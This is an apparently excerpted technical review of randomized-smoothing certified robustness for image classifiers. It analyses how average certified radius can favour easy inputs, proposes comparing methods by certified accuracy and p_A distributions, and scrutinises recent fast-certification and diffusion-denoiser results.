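| Drop, reweight | 0.523 | 81.1 | 0.672 | 68.5 | 0.736 | 48.8 |
| Drop, search | 0.550 | 77.4 | 0.731 | 63.4 | 0.771 | 47.0 |
| Reweight, search | 0.554 | 75.0 | 0.741 | 56.1 | 0.818 | 39.7 |
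| All three | 0.564 | 76.6 | 0.760 | 59.3 | 0.844 | 42.0 |

For σ = 0.5, the first row uses the four-copy Gaussian baseline (0.562) instead of the older single-copy network (0.525) from the paper's ablation table. Dropping hard images lowers plain accuracy by 0.3 points relative to the four-copy baseline, but would appear to raise it by 2.7 points relative to the older network.

At σ = 0.25, dropping and reweighting together leave plain accuracy almost unchanged, at 81.1%. They raise certified accuracy from 66.7% to 69.7% at radius 0.25, from 50.0% to 54.6% at 0.5, and from 32.4% to 38.3% at 0.75. At σ = 0.5, plain accuracy falls by 0.2 points and certified accuracy rises at every larger radius listed. Dropping and reweighting favour easy images more explicitly than anything in SmoothAdv or Consistency, yet they do almost no visible harm at these noise levels. They also produce about half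 of the full method's gain in ACR.

Most of the drop in accuracy at radius 0 comes with the search, which on its own lowers plain accuracy by 4.2 to 5.3 points. Combining the search with reweighting lowers plain accuracy further at the two higher noise levels, to about 12 points below Gaussian training.

When Sun and colleagues added the step of dropping hard images to the other two, plain accuracy rose by 1.6, 3.2 and 2.3 points at the three noise levels, well beyond the variation they found between runs. ACR rose too. One possible reason is that the dropped images were mostly too hard for the network to classify, and trying to fit them only made it memorize noise, which is also the concern behind CAT-RS. Another is that dropping them leaves more draws for borderline images.

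The one exception is at σ = 1.0, where dropping images without the other changes lowers plain accuracy by 4.7 points, more than either of the other changes does alone. Dropping images removes 42% of the training set at that noise level, so some loss of accuracy is to be expected.

Favouring easy inputs and harming hard ones are therefore partly separate. Plain accuracy can't fully settle this, because it misses changes in p_A below one half, which the ablation doesn't list. But the table mostly doesn't show the effect expected if dropping hard training images were the main reason that test images become misclassified.

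### A gentler version

Sun and colleagues also varied the settings one at a time at σ = 0.5. Here are some of their variants next to two earlier methods, with certified accuracy in percent:

| Method or variant | ACR | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main settings | 0.760 | 59.3 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 23.0 |
| Search steps half as long | 0.744 | 64.2 | 51.6 | 38.1 | 17.1 |
| Search steps twice as long | 0.703 | 50.8 | 43.9 | 36.4 | 24.4 |
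| Two search steps instead of six | 0.719 | 66.2 | 51.5 | 36.2 | 14.5 |
| Ten search steps | 0.732 | 54.1 | 45.9 | 37.8 | 24.6 |
| All changes start at epoch 130 | 0.738 | 61.4 | 50.2 | 37.5 | 19.2 |
| Consistency | 0.716 | 64.1 | 50.3 | 35.9 | 16.0 |
| SmoothMix | 0.738 | 60.6 | 49.3 | 37.6 | 20.5 |

Halving the length of the search steps lowers ACR by 0.016 and raises plain accuracy by almost five points. The resulting network is more accurate than Consistency at every listed radius, although the second half of its training still leaves out about the hardest fifth of the training images. Most users would probably prefer this version to the one with the highest ACR. The main settings have the highest ACR, or tie for it, in each of these sweeps, so choosing by ACR again gave up accuracy at small radii for a slightly better average.

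Sun and colleagues present the variant that starts at epoch 130 as a test of when to drop hard images, but in their algorithm the reweighting and the search begin at the same epoch, so the test delays all three changes. After 130 epochs of Gaussian training and only 20 epochs of the modified training, the network has the same ACR as SmoothMix and slightly higher plain accuracy.

The threshold for dropping images matters much less. ACR stayed between 0.74 and 0.76 across the thresholds tested, and plain accuracy hardly changed. A version of the search that limits the change to each coordinate, instead of the total length of the change, had a similar trade-off and reached an ACR of 0.746.

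### What the experiment establishes

A network can reach the best ACR on CIFAR-10 without training on the hardest images after roughly the midpoint of training. A high ACR is therefore no evidence that a network has learned to handle hard inputs. The hardest images may still help early in training, since the network trains on all of them for the first 60 or 70 epochs.

Sun and colleagues' conference poster describes the result as replicating the progress in ACR "WITHOUT Training for General Robustness". That is too strong, because the search used alone produces half or more of the gain, and it neither drops nor down-weights any images. It runs on every copy that the network classifies correctly, including copies of borderline images. The search does strengthen the training signal from easy images, but so do adversarial methods designed for robustness on all inputs.

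The experiment also can't show that earlier methods got their high ACRs in the same way. Two networks can have the same average for different reasons, and the new recipe's success is not independent evidence about SmoothAdv and CAT-RS, because part of the recipe comes from the same family of ideas. In the public summary of their paper, Sun and colleagues say there is "extensive evidence" that the metric has biased the development of algorithms. The experiment adds little support for that claim, which is about what earlier researchers did and why, because it shows only that favouring easy inputs is *sufficient* for a high ACR.

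A more direct test would apply an earlier method's extra loss only to easy images, then only to the others, and see which version keeps the gain. An ablation of CAT-RS comes close to the first half of this test. ACR stayed about the same when the worst-case loss was limited to confident inputs, so these alone seem to be enough for the gain. MACER's hinge skips misclassified inputs by design. For SmoothAdv, Consistency and SmoothMix, it is still unknown which inputs produce the gain.

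Sun and colleagues themselves write that "the field has indeed made progress over the years", because their method and the earlier ones certify more images at large radii. Someone who needs protection against large perturbations benefits from these networks, however they were trained.

They have published their code and models, but nobody seems to have published an independent replication or a reply. The closest to either is the same group's later paper, *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, which chooses a noise level for each input. There, Sun and colleagues trained with Consistency, not the recipe with the record ACR. They chose Consistency because it was the fastest method with competitive results, and noted that any other training method for smoothing could take its place. When training the network that predicts the noise level, they did drop images with a certified radius of zero at every candidate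 noise level. Such images have no best noise level to learn from, so dropping them is little evidence about whether a classifier should ignore them.

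## Metrics for comparing training methods

Sun and colleagues want researchers to stop using ACR and suggest two replacements: the best certified accuracy a method reaches at each radius across noise levels, and the distribution of p_A. Both come from the certified accuracy curve, which most papers already report alongside ACR.

### Certified accuracy at fixed radii

With the full curve of certified accuracy against radius, readers can compare two models at any radius they choose, but one model ranks above the other overall only if its certified accuracy is at least as high at every radius.

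Papers usually report certified accuracy at radii spaced 0.25 apart on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 apart on ImageNet, and a method that leads at every reported radius may still trail in between. At σ = 0.5, for example, CAT-RS leads SmoothMix by 62.3% to 60.6% at radius 0 and by 56.8% to 55.2% at radius 0.25. Certified accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows, so based on these figures, CAT-RS could drop to 56.8% just above radius 0 while SmoothMix is still at 60.6%. The table alone would rule this out only if CAT-RS had at least 60.6% at radius 0.25. Sun and colleagues compared the full curves and found that CAT-RS stays ahead.

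A claim of improvement at all radii must also hold where the lead is smallest. At radius 1.75, CAT-RS certifies 20.6% of images and SmoothMix 20.5%, a difference of about ten images in 10,000. If two models disagree on a tenth of the images, the standard error of their difference is about 0.3 points on 10,000 images and 1.4 points on 500. CAT-RS is therefore clearly better at most radii and about equal at the largest. On the usual 500 ImageNet images, almost no method could be shown to lead at every radius. Showing that a method is better at some radii and not measurably worse at the others is much easier, and is enough for most users.

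### Best accuracy over noise levels

Someone who cares about perturbations of size 0.5 can choose σ for that size. Sun and colleagues therefore suggest comparing methods at each radius by the highest certified accuracy each reaches with any σ. Researchers who work on certificates without random sampling already compare methods this way, training a separate model for each perturbation size.

For Gaussian training, the network with σ = 0.25 is best up to radius 0.5, the one with σ = 0.5 is best at 0.75, and the one with σ = 1.0 is best from 1.0 on. Doing the same for every method in Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results gives this table, in percent, where the last row is their own recipe of dropping hard images, reweighting and searching for errors:

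| Method | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 81.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 34.0 | 23.8 | 13.1 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| MACER | 78.7 | 68.3 | 55.9 | 42.1 | 34.0 | 23.8 | 18.6 | 13.8 |
| SmoothAdv | 73.4 | 65.6 | 57.0 | 47.5 | 33.7 | 24.0 | 18.4 | 13.4 |
| Consistency | 75.8 | 67.4 | 57.5 | 46.0 | 35.9 | 22.9 | 16.6 | 11.6 |
| SmoothMix | 77.1 | 67.6 | 56.8 | 45.0 | 37.6 | 26.4 | 18.6 | 13.6 |
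| CAT-RS | 76.3 | 68.1 | 58.8 | 48.2 | 38.5 | 27.1 | 19.3 | 14.2 |
| Easy-input recipe | 76.6 | 69.1 | 59.3 | 48.3 | 38.9 | 29.0 | 20.6 | 16.1 |

By this measure, MACER and CAT-RS beat Gaussian training at every listed radius except 0. CAT-RS is 5 points behind Gaussian training at radius 0, 1.4 points ahead at 0.25 and almost 15 points ahead at 1.0.

MACER loses much less accuracy at small radii in this table than at a fixed high noise level. At σ = 1.0, its plain accuracy is 12 points below that of Gaussian training, but the gap here is 2.6 points because someone who wanted plain accuracy would not choose σ = 1.0. The remaining gap at radius 0 also depends on the four-copy baseline, since Gaussian training with one copy reaches only 76.6%.

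Sun and colleagues built the recipe in the last row to show that a network can get a high ACR by concentrating on easy inputs, yet it also comes first at every radius except 0 under the metric they recommend. Its lead over CAT-RS is negligible up to 0.75 but reaches 1 to 2 points from 1.5 on. If the recipe could also change its other settings with the radius, it would tie with Gaussian training at radius 0, since reweighting alone gives 81.3% there. The recipe does well under this metric because an input that is hard at σ = 1.0 may be easy at σ = 0.25, and a different network can handle it there. The metric measures what a method can achieve for a known perturbation size and does not show whether training neglected hard inputs.

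No single network achieves all the figures in a row of the table. The CAT-RS network with 76.3% plain accuracy certifies no inputs at radius 1.0, and the one with 27.1% certified accuracy at radius 1.5 has a plain accuracy of 62.3%. The table therefore doesn't help someone who must use one network for perturbations of unknown size.

The result also depends on how many networks each method can choose from. Adding a noise level can raise the best accuracy but never lower it, so every method needs the same list of noise levels. The same goes for settings such as MACER's hinge weight or the size of SmoothAdv's attack. Choosing the best network on the test images also tends to inflate its measured accuracy. If three networks are equally good and their measured accuracies have independent errors of one point, the highest measured accuracy will be about 0.85 points too high on average. Choosing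 σ on separate validation images avoids this bias.

### The distribution of p_A

Certified accuracy also depends on the certification budget, which users may want to reduce. For this case, Sun and colleagues also suggest reporting, for each probability p, the share of test inputs whose p_A is at least p, measured with a large N. They call one model better than another if its share is at least as high for every p from 0.5 to 1.

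A ranking by this rule holds for any sampling budget N and any α, because an input with a higher p_A is always more likely to get a certificate at a given radius. If one model has more inputs with p_A above p than another, for every threshold p, it therefore has a higher expected certified accuracy at every radius. Inputs with p_A below one half have little effect on this comparison, since they get a certificate for the correct label with probability at most α.

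The distribution can also predict certified accuracy under a budget that nobody has tested. Suppose a user wants a radius of 0.5 at σ = 1 and can afford only N = 100 copies, with α = 0.01:

1. The radius requires a lower confidence bound of Φ(0.5) = 0.69 on p_A.
2. With 100 copies, the bound reaches 0.69 only if at least 81 of them get the correct label, so the required p_A is about 0.81.
3. In the network trained with Sun and colleagues' recipe, 31.6% of test inputs have a p_A of at least 0.81. This is the predicted certified accuracy.

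The prediction takes no new runs of the network. It is slightly approximate because the third step treats 0.81 as a sharp cutoff. An input with a p_A of 0.75 gets at least 81 correct copies about 10% of the time, and one with a p_A of 0.85 falls short of 81 about 11% of the time. These errors largely cancel if similar numbers of inputs lie on either side of the cutoff.

The conversion also works in reverse, so one can compute the distributions of older methods from their published curves. At N = 100,000 and α = 0.001, a p_A of 0.81 gives a radius of about 0.86. The same network certifies 33.9% of inputs at radius 0.75 and 31.1% at 1.0, and linear interpolation gives 32.6% at 0.86. This is one point above the figure Sun and colleagues read from the distribution, so interpolating between published radii is accurate enough for most purposes.

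These conversions can reveal differences between methods that don't appear at the standard budget. At σ = 1.0, radius 0.5 and N = 100,000, Sun and colleagues' recipe and Gaussian training both certify 36.5% of the test images. With N = 100 and α = 0.01, the recipe falls to about 32% and Gaussian training to about 27%. Gaussian training loses more because more of its inputs have a p_A only slightly above the level needed for certification with the large budget.

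At a fixed σ, N and α, however, the distribution of p_A contains the same information as the certified accuracy curve. The radius is a fixed function of p_A, so the two plots differ only in the labels on the horizontal axis. In most comparisons the curves cross, and switching plots cannot settle which model is better. Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results cover seven methods at three noise levels, which gives 63 pairs of models with equal σ. One model is at least as good as the other at every printed radius in only nine pairs: five at σ = 0.25, one at 0.5 and three at 1.0. None of these nine pairs includes Gaussian training.

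Comparing models by p_A only makes sense when they have the same σ. Under Gaussian training, the share of inputs with a p_A of at least 0.84 is 66.7% at σ = 0.25, 45.7% at σ = 0.5 and 23.8% at σ = 1.0. The share is highest at σ = 0.25, but a p_A of 0.84 gives a certified radius of only 0.25 there, compared with 1.0 at σ = 1.0.

The rule also gives no information about p_A below one half, even though Sun and colleagues' main criticism is that training neglects hard inputs. A plot of the distribution can show this range, but published accuracy curves don't contain the necessary data. Researchers would have to record how often the correct label was predicted for each misclassified input.

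p_A is also enough only for the one-sided certificate, not for the two-label form. Delattre and colleagues propose a further certificate that uses a bound on how fast the base classifier's own outputs can change. With it, two networks that have the same p_A on every input can have different certified radii.

### What papers reported in 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers on smoothing base their main comparisons on certified accuracy instead of ACR. *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, by Sun and colleagues, reports certified accuracy at up to eleven radii. Three 2026 papers that aim to make certification faster also report certified accuracy, along with the amount of computation required. But all four papers propose new ways to certify, whereas ACR was mainly used to rank training methods, so they are weak evidence that the field is dropping it. One 2026 paper, on certified regression, chooses σ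 by the area under the accuracy curve, which is the equivalent of ACR.

A different problem in the three papers on faster certification is that "certified" no longer always means the same thing. The standard certificate limits the risk of error to α for each input. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) train a second network to predict, from a single pass over the clean image, how often the base classifier would return each label under noise. They then subtract a fixed safety margin from the top probability and compute the radius as usual. They choose the margin on held-out images so that the reduced probability is too high for at most a quarter of inputs on average.

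On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, this method certified 70.3% of test images with the correct label, while ordinary smoothing with 10,000 copies certified 70.9%. The two methods' guarantees are not equivalent. The permitted errors could all fall on certified images, so more than a third of those might have an overstated radius. Park and colleagues also set α = 0.25 for ordinary smoothing in this comparison, 250 times the usual value. They repeat their own method with a total risk as low as 0.01.

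Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, also guarantee a low error rate only on average. They use a quick test to decide whether to trust a prediction, and calibrate it so that, even under attack, at most 5% of inputs pass the test with a changed prediction. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, ordinary smoothing certified 70.1% of the images, including those it misclassified. The quick test alone accepted 56.1%, and a version that runs the full certificate whenever the quick test rejects an image accepted 72.4%. The extra images had all failed the full certificate, so the higher figure reflects a weaker guarantee, not a more robust network. The guarantee also doesn't hold for any particular class or group of inputs, as the paper points out, so most of the errors could fall on the hard ones.

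*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figures. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, it reports 85.4% certified accuracy at radius 0 and 75.2% at radius 1.0 for a network trained without noise. CAT-RS has 38.5% at radius 1.0. But Lin and colleagues run the network on the clean image instead of on noisy copies. They estimate its response to noise by linear extrapolation and turn the result into an approximate distribution of label probabilities. They then draw 100,000 samples from that distribution and compute the usual confidence bound.

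This bound allows for sampling error but not for errors in the extrapolation, which is reliable only for small noise. These errors can be large. In Lin and colleagues' own table, a network trained without noise had a certified accuracy of 8.4% at radius 0 and zero at radius 1.0 when computed with real noisy copies. A certificate for the correct label is valid only if the smoothed classifier returns that label, so most of the 85.4% cannot be valid for a smoothed version of such a network. The extrapolated figures therefore don't belong in a ranking with standard ones.

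The same table lists 74.0% at radius 1.0 for UCAN, a 2025 method that uses different amounts of noise in different coordinates. With such noise, the guaranteed l2 distance depends on the coordinate with the least noise, so computing σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) with an average σ would overstate it. Comparing UCAN with methods that use uniform noise therefore requires checking how the radius was converted.

### Certified accuracy with a diffusion denoiser

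Among systems with the standard certificate, the strongest competitors to the trained networks are those that put a diffusion model in front of a pretrained classifier. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step, and a single step is enough to clean up a noisy copy. Carlini and colleagues introduced this kind of system in 2023. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun and colleagues certified it with N = 10,000. The next table compares its best accuracy over noise levels with the best that any of the seven trained methods reached at the same radius, in percent:

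| Dataset | System | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best trained network | 81.3 | 59.3 | 38.9 | 29.0 | 20.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion denoiser | 86.6 | 57.0 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | Best trained network | 66.7 | 55.8 | 44.0 | 37.8 | 27.0 |
| ImageNet | Diffusion denoiser | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 24.0 |

The denoiser is clearly better at small radii, and on ImageNet it leads by about 8 points up to radius 1.0, but the trained networks are better at large radii, by a wide margin on CIFAR-10. Sun and colleagues chose the network from their own easy-input recipe when they needed a strong classifier for σ = 1.0 in one of their later CIFAR-10 experiments.

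The table does not report the best known results. It uses the classifier as its developers released it, and Carlini and colleagues found that fine-tuning it on denoised images improves certified accuracy considerably. The smaller sampling budget also lowers the denoiser's certified accuracy at some radii. For example, certifying a radius of 1.5 at σ = 0.5, which is three times the noise level, requires a p_A of about 0.9997 with 10,000 noisy copies of the input, but only 0.999 with 100,000.

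The table also doesn't compare training methods on equal terms. On ImageNet, the denoiser has 552 million parameters and the classifier behind it has 305 million, while the trained networks are ResNet-50s with about 26 million. On CIFAR-10, the denoising system has 137 million parameters and the trained networks have fewer than 2 million. A lead of 8 points may come from model size or pretraining as much as from denoising. To judge a loss such as MACER's or CAT-RS's, researchers need to hold the network fixed, or apply the loss to the large system as well.

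### Methods that choose σ for each input

A system that picks a noise level for each input covers all radii at once, which makes it hard to place in any of these comparisons. Sun and colleagues' results for their dual system on ImageNet illustrate the difficulty (in percent):

| System | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser, σ = 0.5 for all inputs | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
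| Denoiser, σ = 1.0 for all inputs | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Dual system, same classifier | 67.8 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 15.6 |
| Dual system, fine-tuned classifier | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |
| Multiscale | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |

Sun and colleagues use Multiscale, an earlier per-input method that Jeong and Shin published in 2024, as their main baseline. Multiscale gives each input the largest noise level that yields a certificate. The fine-tuned dual system beats it by 3 to 7 points at the three middle radii but does worse at radii 0 and 2.0.

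When the best σ is chosen for each radius, systems with fixed noise beat the dual system at all five radii, even if only the dual system's classifier is fine-tuned. This comparison is partly unfair to the dual system, because σ is chosen with the radius already known. But a single fixed system with σ = 0.5 also beats it at every radius up to 1.5, and the dual system does better only at 2.0, where it certifies 17%. On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned dual system is also behind the off-the-shelf denoiser with σ = 0.5 at radii 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.25.

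The best-over-σ curve is still a useful baseline here, because a system that chose σ perfectly would at least match it. Such a system would always pick the noise level that gives an input its largest correct certificate, without reducing the certified radius in the process. It would therefore certify at radius r every input that any fixed σ correctly certifies at r. With the same classifier, the dual system falls 7 to 12 points below the curve on ImageNet, because it sometimes chooses the wrong σ and because its final radius cannot exceed the distance within which its choice of σ stays the same.

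A fair test of a per-input method should include every fixed σ it can choose from, with the same classifier, the same fine-tuning and the same total α. It should also count the time spent choosing σ. With 10,000 copies, certification took 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for the dual system, 20.2 for Multiscale on average and 14.1 for fixed noise. Using the extra time for more copies at a fixed σ would change little, since increasing the number of copies from 10,000 to 16,000 raises the largest possible radius only from 3.2σ to 3.3σ.

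Some older per-input methods store the regions around earlier test inputs and assign a noise level to each region, so the result for one image can depend on which images came before it. Their certified accuracy is reproducible only if the designers also publish the order of the test images.

### What a comparison has to state

The works discussed here used quite different settings:

| Work | Copies per input | α | What the guarantee limits |
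|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, on ACR | 100,000 | 0.001 | sampling error for each input |
| Sun and colleagues, dual system | 10,000 | 0.001 | sampling error for each input |
| Park and colleagues | 1 clean pass | 0.25 | error on average over inputs |
| Zargarbashi and colleagues | 51, including 50 for the label | 0.05 | error on average over inputs |
| Lin and colleagues | 1 clean pass | 0.001 | sampling error within an approximation |

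With 10,000 noisy copies of the input, increasing α from 0.001 to 0.25 raises the largest certifiable radius from 3.2σ to 3.6σ. This alone can make certified accuracy positive at radii between those two values, where it would otherwise be zero.

Researchers should also name the exact test images and train each method several times. Over three runs of Sun and colleagues' recipe, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of up to 0.44 points, so a half-point lead between single runs is weak evidence that one method is better.

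A comparison should state the noise level used in training separately from the one used in certification. Park and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.5 and certified it at 0.25, which is unusual and makes their accuracies hard to compare with others at σ = 0.25. The comparison should also state the architecture, any pretraining, and the training cost, including the number of noisy copies per image.

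For every test image, researchers could also publish how many of the N noisy copies were given the correct label and how many were given each other label. Certification already produces these counts. With them, anyone could compute ACR, the accuracy curve and the full distribution of p_A, including the part below one half, and compare two models image by image. Sun and colleagues have released the data behind their distributions of p_A, which provides some of this information.
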